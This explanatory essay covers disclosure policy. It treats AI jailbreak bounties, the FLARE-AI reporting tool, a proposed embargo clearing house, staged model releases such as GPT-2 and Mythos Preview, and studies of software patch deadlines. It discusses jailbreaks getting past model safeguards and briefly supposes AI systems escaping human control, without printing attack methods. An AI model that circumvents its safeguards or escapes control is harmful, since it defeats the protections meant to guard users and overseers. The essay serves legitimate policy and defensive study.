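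British officials are more favourable to such programmes. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered in the Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* how far software's disclosure methods can be adapted for AI. They thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be a useful way to reduce the risk, as disclosure has been for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also suggested good practice for bounty programmes and for programmes that only take in reports, drawing on the Institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents. They warned that companies without the right preparations might not handle reports properly, according to the trade publication Professional Security.

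### One report for many recipients

The 2024 proposal to extend software's disclosure customs to AI models defined a flaw broadly, to include any unexpected behaviour outside the designer's intent. Shayne Longpre and others continued this work in a 2025 paper on how outsiders report flaws. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, a working tool based on these ideas.

The team first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and three accept anonymous reports. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the reporter has already published or is about to. The people who receive reports consider this information vital for deciding what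 to handle first.

Nine systems out of 12 sounds much more open than what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, but the two accounts mostly cover different programmes. For example, the comparison includes Anthropic's general bug bounty, which allows publication but excludes jailbreaks, and omits the weapons bounties, which have strict agreements. So a system can count as open to disclosure even though its rules don't help someone with a dangerous jailbreak.

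FLARE-AI works in a few steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The tool chooses further questions based on the answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. It produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
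4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to chosen developers, security agencies and databases.

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the tool stops and refers them to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the other 12 systems gives guidance on this. The tool stores no reports by default, so it doesn't build up a collection of working jailbreaks that someone could steal.

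It saves a researcher from filling in multiple forms, but it can't make a developer read the report or agree to an embargo. The paper describes early feedback from security researchers who tried prototypes, but leaves for later work whether people report more or developers respond faster. As with any embargo, sharing the report more widely makes a leak more likely. A reporter could lower the risk by sending the full text only to affected developers and a general description to the databases.

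### A clearing house with an embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to coordinate the disclosure of jailbreaks, as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports year-round after checking who the reporters are, and grade every jailbreak by one published standard. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave developers reasonable time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund the developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

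Such an organisation would solve several of the problems above. Researchers could send all their reports to one address, and a company could no longer quietly give jailbreaks of its own models a low severity grade. It would end the uncertainty about warning competitors. Some of the preparatory work has already been done. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, and Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

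The organisation would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which spies and criminals would want. It would depend on money from the companies it graded, and they might be reluctant to pay for figures that embarrass them. A developer may also hesitate to join while its competitors stay out, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to promise to adopt a shared severity standard if the others do. In the meantime, they want companies to publish their own grading standards and keep their programmes open all year.

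They don't say how long the embargo should last, which is hard to settle because it's hard to define a fix. Close variants might still work if the embargo ended once developers had blocked the reported text, but an embargo that lasted until the vulnerability was gone might never end. Project Zero had similar arguments over whether a flaw counted as fixed, and now sets a date that doesn't depend on whether it does. This approach would suit jailbreaks too, provided that researchers published only a general account on that date and kept the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. The public would then learn that the jailbreak existed and how each developer had responded. If the jailbreak affected an open-weight model, the full text would have to stay confidential for as long as people were using copies of the model.

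## The case for withholding AI capability findings

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can try to block it, but there is no such fix once AI models have become good at breaking into computers or helping a novice work with dangerous germs. People who favour withholding such findings, or the models behind them, want to give everyone else time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. The paper recommends adaptation because restricting a capability gets harder as more developers reach it, and because restrictions also stop useful work.

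### Models, methods and results

A developer can withhold the model, the method for building it or eliciting the dangerous behaviour, or the result, meaning the fact that such a capability is possible. Each choice stops different people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. A finished model mainly helps people who can't afford to train one. Code helps people with modest skills, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. A new scientific idea helps experts who were already close to finding it.

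If a developer withholds even the result, nobody outside prepares for it. Anyone who wants to give society time to prepare therefore has to publish the result, or at least tell the people who will build the defences, while withholding the model or the method. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it announced what its model Claude Mythos Preview could do but gave access only to selected organisations.

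### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but attackers can't do it yet because only the most advanced models are good enough. It is similar to the diffusion lag, but can start earlier if people see the capability coming.

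Toner argues that although training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop anyone from using AI to attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more machines. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to suspect everyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that trying to withhold a capability forever would be both ineffective and oppressive, but that a delay is worth having.

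Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. In 2025 she thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Governments could use it to improve the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies rework their security. She says she is not an expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch.

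Suppose the buffer lasts *B* months, a defence takes *A* months to build, and defenders wait *d* months before they start. If the sum is above zero, the period without protection is:

unprotected months = *d* + *A* − *B*

Suppose there is a buffer of 18 months before open release, and defenders start work six months into it on a defence that takes 20 months. People would then go without protection for eight months. Delaying open release by four months would halve that gap, as would starting the defence four months sooner. But the delay achieves nothing if defenders respond by starting four months later.

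Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive together, and operators of critical infrastructure may be very hard to reform. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

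### GPT-2

OpenAI tried this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. In February it published a paper and the smallest version, but withheld the largest version and the training data. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from software security. In May it announced that it would release larger versions in stages. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as model size increased.

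The sizes in the table are counts of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI announced the full model |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI released sample outputs and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
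| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released a better detector |

Some of the people who replicated GPT-2 wanted to show that delaying its release was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University published their version to demonstrate that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced on Twitter that he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance, according to CSET, though he later decided against it. Other groups followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back their larger models. By then the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of the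 one OpenAI was still withholding.

Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the full release of GPT-2 on 5 November. OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. It conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could build such models without its help.

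The defence wasn't ready, though. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text from the largest model, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in regular use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 is machine-written. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by humans, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

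The lack of misuse may mean the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Brown students' version was public before November and OpenAI still saw no clear abuse. OpenAI also kept to its plan after larger models had appeared, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The GPT-2 release is therefore better evidence about whether a developer can carry out a staged release than about whether one protects anybody.

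In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before releasing the model itself, but somebody leaked it after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That review found no standard length for the stages of a release, and noted that serious research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

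### Why publication may help attackers more in AI

The debate over GPT-2 prompted Shevlane and Dafoe to compare publishing AI research with disclosing software flaws. They noticed that AI researchers who published similar models often borrowed arguments from software experts, for example that attackers would build the model anyway and that defenders need to study it. These arguments work for software because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

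AI misuse often exploits people's habits, which are much harder to change than code. In one case, criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit few people would want to give up. Software that detected artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes misidentify real callers as fake.

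A detector can also help attackers. The University of Washington team built a text generator called Grover and a detector for its output. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could publish only the articles it misses.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would have made the discovery without the publication. The defenders are often large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could work out the idea themselves. Some governments could too, but most fraudsters could not. Publication therefore gives more new knowledge to the attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's extreme example is nuclear engineering, where knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but not a shelter.

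Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and should ignore the argument, often made for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation comes true. However, a single team still has to decide what to do in a field with no such rule, where withholding a finding may protect people for only a few weeks.

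They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of companies. They also wrote before AI models could find serious software flaws in large numbers. The comparison with software works better for that capability, because each flaw the model finds has a maintainer who may be able to fix it. A developer that withholds such a model can therefore give defenders useful work to do in the meantime.

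### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) that no one, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It promised a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards", but gave no date.

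This condition concerns Anthropic's own product, not the defences of the people at risk. Anthropic could meet it while thousands of flaws were still unfixed, and the company expected many others to have equally capable models soon, perhaps without such safeguards. It is also hard to say when safeguards are strong enough. The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak shows how quickly people can come to disagree about that.

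At first the partners also had to keep what they found within the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had wanted this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now say that they take part. They may also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they leave time for patching and omit details that attackers could use. Around the same time Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

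Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers and give ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced requests. This lets many more people use the rest of the model, but a good jailbreak could undo the restriction. Withholding the whole model would prevent outsiders from jailbreaking it, although they might still steal it.

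### Two biological findings

Biologists have more experience of withholding findings until a condition is met. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no effective antitoxin yet. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that withholding the sequence also severely limited how many laboratories could develop one.

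When other laboratories received samples, they found that, contrary to the original team's claims, the toxin was less novel than reported and an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The condition for publishing the sequence had therefore been met from the start, and wider access might have revealed this sooner.

The second case came much closer to coordinated disclosure. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence could be dangerous. Around October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft discovered that AI design tools could get harmful proteins past these checks. They told a few trusted people, including US officials, and worked with the companies on a fix. Around July 2024, they shared the problem and the improved screening with an industry consortium of more than 40 members, according to a Microsoft Research podcast. A public draft followed in December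 2024, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

The nine months of secrecy before July 2024 had a clear purpose and ended when the repair was ready, but the team still had to decide what to do with the detailed data and code. Experts gave contradictory advice, and the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the details the team had held back. The team sorted the material into three tiers by how much it might help someone do harm. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now checks who is asking for access and why. It tells rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply.

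These controls have no end date. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company gave the non-profit an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, and that to its knowledge no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit focused on nuclear and biological threats, similarly proposes matching access to the level of risk. A tool that predicts how an emerging virus will behave could help people develop vaccines or design a worse virus, so NTI would check users instead of closing the tool to everyone.

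| Finding | What its holders kept back | What would end the restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence | An antitoxin | An existing antitoxin turned out to work |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models | Completion of a staged plan | Full release after nine months, without a reliable detector |
| DNA screening, 2023 | The whole finding | Better screening | Ready around July 2024 |
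| DNA screening, 2025 | Sensitive data and code | Nothing | Access by application, in perpetuity |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model | Far stronger safeguards | Not met as of 22 May 2026 |

Meeting a condition once may not be enough. James Diggans, who co-authored the screening paper and works at a DNA-synthesis company, wanted researchers to repeat the study every six months because the AI tools in it were already two years old.

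### When no end date is safe

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some people conclude that the most dangerous information should stay secret for good. Tessa Alexanian, who helped design the access scheme for the screening paper, heard this from some experts her team consulted, who thought the possible consequences of something like an engineered flu were too terrible to justify ever sharing such information.

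The case for withholding findings is that publication is permanent and a defence may never come. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example. Lewis and colleagues note that some information becomes more dangerous with age because the techniques needed to use it get cheaper. They also argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

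If scientists have a 5% chance each year of finding a defence, the chance that they still have none is 60% after ten years (0.95^10) and 21% after 30. A ten-year embargo would therefore probably end too soon. An embargo that lasts until a defence is found avoids this mistake, but it may never end.

The same calculation also weakens the case for secrecy. If outsiders have a 5% chance each year of discovering the information themselves, they have a 79% chance of discovering it within 30 years. A supporter of permanent withholding can answer that the discoverer may also be careful, and that every year without an attack is worth having.

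Lewis and colleagues would judge each case separately rather than recommend permanent secrecy, and would publish in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers. They thought the botulinum toxin might be used by terrorists but was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so they leaned towards at least limited disclosure. They would demand stronger reasons for publishing work like a 2001 mousepox study, which raised fears of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. Yet some experts thought even that study had done good, because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Secrecy can also make natural threats harder to detect, since scientists who monitor bird flu for dangerous changes need to know which ones to look for.

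Permanent withholding makes most sense for specific knowledge with a terrible worst case and little use in defence, such as complete instructions for a weapon. It makes less sense for a general capability, which other developers will reach without seeing the original finding. Toner's cost argument applies here, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar point. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. These efforts had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

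### Insiders, outside checks and publicity

Critics of Glasswing object that 40 to 50 organisations get to see what Mythos can do before everyone else. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the new terms widen access to the findings but not to the model. Outsiders benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes software they use, and US banks with access have passed findings on to smaller banks. But a small software company still can't run Mythos on its own code. Anthropic has offered defenders tools that work with its public models, which it says can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

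Restricted access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. Anthropic has said that Mythos writes a working exploit on its first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Some outside evidence also suggests that the model is highly capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. But these testers could use the model only because Anthropic let them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that people might think auditors would lose early access if they reported unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release. Such a board might also have sent the botulinum samples to other laboratories sooner.

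A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is, which is a good reason to want independent tests. The claim may still be true, and the company gives up sales while it waits. Publicity can also attract the wrong people. OpenAI saw people online discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* attributes to press attention. Lewis and colleagues give a much worse example, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. They add that attackers learn which ideas experts consider dangerous from loud disputes over whether to publish them.

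Withholding a finding makes it harder to use the delay to prepare society, since people won't prepare for something they haven't heard of. Microsoft's researchers could avoid this problem by warning the DNA companies privately, because an industry consortium could reach many of them at once. Nobody has a similar way to reach everyone who will need to defend a computer against a model like Mythos.

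## Do deadlines bring fixes sooner?

Supporters of fixed deadlines and of immediate publication both believe that publicity, or the threat of it, makes developers work faster. Researchers can't observe a developer repairing the same flaw both with and without that pressure, so they have to compare different flaws, which may also differ in other ways that affect how long a repair takes.

### What happens after publication

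*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. It estimated that disclosure made developers 137% more likely to release a patch, and that publishing a flaw at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Patches came faster from open-source developers and for severe flaws. The journal version is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

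Twenty-nine days is a large effect, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to fix a flaw if it stays secret and 31 if it is published, and users install the fix immediately. By the formula in the first section, publishing at once reduces the damage only if more than 31/60, or about half, of the attackers already have the flaw.

The estimate may also be wrong because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A finder may go public because attackers are already using the flaw, which would make the developer hurry anyway, or after hearing that a patch is days away. Either would make publicity look more effective than it is. Publicity could also look less effective than it is, if finders keep the worst flaws private and developers repair those first. Who reports a flaw may also matter, since developers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC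 did not handle. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC's contacts and analysis might explain this.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's data, which covered 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, published flaws survived longer than private ones. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer after a private report, or 63% longer in a revised model. It seems to have read the 35% result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the coefficients for severity and open-source software are positive, as one would expect from the original study. The average effect of a private report is also positive, so unless the blog mislabelled the variable, its analysis links private reports to faster patches, contrary to its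 conclusion. By the blog's own account, the model also fits the data poorly, so the reanalysis is weak evidence for either side.

Both analyses measure what developers do after publication, but supporters of deadlines want the threat of publication to prompt a fix beforehand. If the threat always worked, there would be no publications of unfixed flaws to study.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero's figures come closer to testing the threat. By early 2020, developers had fixed 97.7% of its reported flaws within 90 days. The average time to fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched*. The average had been about 80 days three years earlier, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*. Only one flaw exceeded its deadline in 2021, though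 14% needed the grace period.

These numbers are consistent with deadlines bringing fixes sooner, but Project Zero gave every developer the same standard deadline, so there is no comparison group. Developers may have become faster for other reasons. Willis saw no significant shift after the 2020 rule change, even though the yearly average fell by 13 days. The average also depends on which products the team examined each year.

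Project Zero is also an unusual finder. Schoen (2022) counted 376 reports under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, and 64% of them went to Microsoft, Apple or Google itself. These companies have paid security teams and reputations to protect. They know that Project Zero usually keeps to its dates and that the press will notice when it publishes an unfixed flaw. A student who gives a small company the same deadline can't count on any of this. Even among well-funded developers, the deadline explains only part of the timing. SecurityWeek reported that fixes took an average of 38 days for Firefox and 73 for WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser.

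More recent results look worse. On the public list that Google Project Zero updated on 3 November 2026, 46 of the year's reports had reached the end of their 90 days. Developers had closed 37 of them (80%) in time and three late, and six were still open. These figures leave out newer reports, because counting only those already fixed would overstate how quickly developers fix bugs.

Five of the six open reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. Three of those five were more than four months past their deadline, so a public deadline evidently doesn't always bring a fix on time, even when colleagues set it.

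Developers closed only 15 of the 46 reports within 30 days, the deadline Project Zero will use from 2028. They didn't have to be that quick in 2026, so this doesn't show that two thirds of reports will miss the deadline. The Linux kernel and FreeType, a program for drawing text, already come close to meeting it. Eight of their nine fixes took 28 days or less, and the ninth took 31 days.

### GNOME's shorter deadline

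GNOME makes desktop software for Linux. Michael Catanzaro, who had tracked its security reports since 2020, noticed that maintainers, the people responsible for each program, usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or did not fix it at all. GNOME (2026) therefore cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that most maintainers who fix a flaw during the embargo do so in the first 30 days.

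If Catanzaro is right, the old deadline hardly influenced the maintainers. The quick ones finished long before it, and the others missed it. Publication still helped, because once the flaw was public and had an official identifier, people who didn't normally maintain the program would sometimes try to fix it.

Suppose maintainers fix 60 flaws out of 100 within two weeks, and outsiders fix the other 40 four weeks after publication. Moving the deadline from day 90 to day 30 brings those 40 fixes forward by 60 days and cuts the average wait by 24 days, although nobody works faster. This is a good argument for a short deadline at GNOME, but not at a company whose code outsiders can't fix. Catanzaro gave no counts, and a few maintainers may have used the later weeks of the 90 days to fix flaws. He also rejected immediate publication because he thought it would be unkind to maintainers, who might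 feel pressured to drop everything.

### Thousands of reports

Project Zero and GNOME deal with far fewer reports than language models can now produce. ITPro cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that fixing them was "a completely different story".

Anthropic's dashboard showed that by 22 May 2026 developers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws the company had reported, or about 6%. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or about 12%, according to Anthropic. Both shares depend on how recently Anthropic sent the reports, so they don't show that nearly all maintainers ignore the reports or that maintainers became twice as fast over the summer.

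Suppose a company sends 100 reports at the start of each month, and every fix takes exactly three months. After six months, maintainers have fixed 400 of its 600 reports, or 67%. If it sends 1,000 reports in the sixth month instead of 100, the share drops to 27%, even though every fix still takes three months. Anthropic's total grew by about 3,500 between the two dates, so many of its reports were new.

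Some reports may also still be waiting for a maintainer to look at them, as maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087. Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly, without a check by an outside security firm, and says these may include false positives. Other flaws are real but will never be fixed, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company also found in November that many of its reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them, which raised the patched share without any new patches.

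The two counts set a rough upper limit on the share of reports patched. By 2 November, all 1,596 earlier reports were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, maintainers had patched at most 39% of them. The limit would be higher if many of the reports were duplicates, or if maintainers released patches that Anthropic missed. But it is probably still well below the 80% that developers fixed within 90 days for Project Zero, even though most of these reports had the same 90-day deadline. A deadline may be much less effective for thousands of reports spread over 680 open-source projects than for a few dozen reports to large companies.

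### More reports than maintainers can handle

A maintainer who can repair 10 flaws a month and receives 15 will have a backlog of 30 after six months, whatever the deadline. Unless the maintainer finds more time or help, a shorter deadline can only change the order in which flaws are fixed. If developers fix the flaws Project Zero reports before worse ones, as some warned, users will become less safe, but the team's figures will show only a shorter average repair time.

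Marcus Hutchins's warning about burnout also applies to the people who run the deadlines. Catanzaro called tracking GNOME's security reports "largely a secretarial duty", but after nearly six years he was tired of it and decided to take no new reports from 1 November 2026. Nobody else was tracking them when he announced this in July.

Rushing can also make patches worse. According to SecurityWeek, Project Zero itself warned that developers might be rushing patches to avoid publication. A hasty patch that leaves part of the flaw in place still counts as a quick fix in the averages.

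Finders can reduce maintainers' work by supplying the patch. Francis Perron of the Linux Foundation said that its staff would check reports, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before any disclosure, while trying to involve maintainers early. Jan Schaumann (2026) asked on oss-security whether those two promises conflicted. They may well conflict, because the patch saves less time for a maintainer who helps design it, and a maintainer who first sees it when it is finished may have to rewrite it. Still, checking a good patch usually takes less time than writing one.

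Finders can also pace their reports. Anthropic decides when to contact maintainers based on how severe a flaw is and how many reports they already have. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but unreported flaws wait in Anthropic's queue instead. The time from report to fix can therefore fall while the time from discovery to fix stays the same.

Project Zero is phasing in its shorter deadlines. According to The Verge Today's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, Willis thought in 2021 that even a direct move to 60 days, with another 30 for installation, would probably be too abrupt. The new schedule gives developers more than a year to prepare for a 30-day deadline. Project Zero calls it "challenging but realistic". Help Net Security reports that developers have begun to try fixes other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the faulty code. This can protect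 users until a proper repair is ready, though they may lose a feature in the meantime.

Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys accepts that worse flaws may have to wait, but he told ITPro that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. His argument is persuasive only if attackers would find the reported flaw about as soon as the worse one that has to wait.

### A deadline for users

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for US federal agencies to deal with flaws in the systems they run. The directive places no duty on the software's developers.

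An agency must consider whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it would give the attacker. According to CyberScoop, the agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Agencies can defer lower-risk flaws. They had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must start following the new timelines by 7 December.

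FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, is extending similar rules to its providers. Those that have not adopted the rules by 7 December can follow a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose their certification. Few open-source maintainers face a similar penalty for missing a deadline. FedRAMP also lets providers protect a system without fully repairing it, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet.

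The directive matters here because users are exposed until the developer has fixed the flaw and they have installed the patch. Getting users to install the patch in ten days instead of 30 shortens their exposure as much as getting the developer to finish in 30 days instead of 50, and it may be easier, especially when the developer is an overworked volunteer. Faster installation also makes Project Zero's 30-day rule less dangerous for agencies, since a fix on day 29 would leave them exposed for only a few days after publication.

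But agencies can't install a patch that doesn't exist, and the three-day limit applies only after CISA knows that attackers have used the flaw. Inside Privacy notes that CISA strongly encourages others to adopt similar practices, but CISA can't compel private companies or households to do so.

### How to test it

Finders will soon shorten their deadlines on different dates, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Anthropic will shorten its deadlines on 1 January 2027, and Project Zero will do so on 2 February 2027 and again on 3 January 2028. OpenAI will presumably keep its open-ended timelines, so the flaws it reports to the same projects could serve as a comparison.

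A researcher would measure how much the time to fix changes for each group and subtract one change from the other:

effect of the deadline = (change where the deadline shortened) − (change where it did not)

If the typical time to fix Anthropic's reports fell from 80 days to 40, while the typical time for OpenAI's reports to the same projects fell from 70 to 60, the estimated effect would be a 30-day reduction. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that sped up both groups, such as better tools for writing patches. The estimate would be misleading if maintainers fixed Anthropic's reports sooner by delaying OpenAI's, so the researcher should also check whether OpenAI's reports took longer to fix than before.

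Project Zero's own dates allow a simpler comparison between reports sent just before and just after each change, but there may be too few reports. Of the 23 reports the team lists from October 2026, 14 went to Apple, three to Samsung and six to four other companies, so one company's release schedule could determine the result.

Anthropic's two deadlines allow another test, since a flaw just above the line between medium and high severity gets 15 fewer days than one just below it. Researchers should group flaws by Claude's first rating because maintainers can influence the final one. Anthropic records the first rating before anyone else reviews the finding and includes it in the text used to compute the published hash.

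Whichever comparison they use, researchers should time every report from the day the finder sent it, including those without a fix, and compare the shares fixed by days 30, 60 and 90. They should also record how many patches needed a second repair, how long other flaws in the same project went unfixed, and when users installed the fixes. Developers have known about the new dates since November 2026 and may start fixing flaws faster before then, which would hide part of the effect. The federal directive's December date is also close to Anthropic's January one, which makes their effects harder to separate.

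Anthropic could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some projects a 45-day deadline for medium-severity flaws and others the 90 days it allows now. No maintainer would get less time than the new policy already provides. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share fixed by day 60 would take roughly 400 independent reports in each group, and more in practice because flaws in one project share a maintainer. Anthropic's total grew by several times that number between May and November.

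## How long a flaw stays secret, and what publication adds

Publishing on a fixed date can do harm when attackers would not have found the flaw by themselves, even if deadlines bring fixes sooner. That harm depends on *s*, which in the earlier formula is the share of attackers who already have the flaw. Researchers can't survey attackers, so they count how often other people find the same flaw. The two main studies date from 2017, before language models could find serious flaws in large numbers.

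### Two counts of rediscovery

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that an anonymous company had collected between 2002 and 2016. The Intercept (2017) noted that hackers were using these exploits in real operations, whereas earlier studies had relied on manufactured data or on flaws submitted to bug bounty programmes. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the company's stock in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

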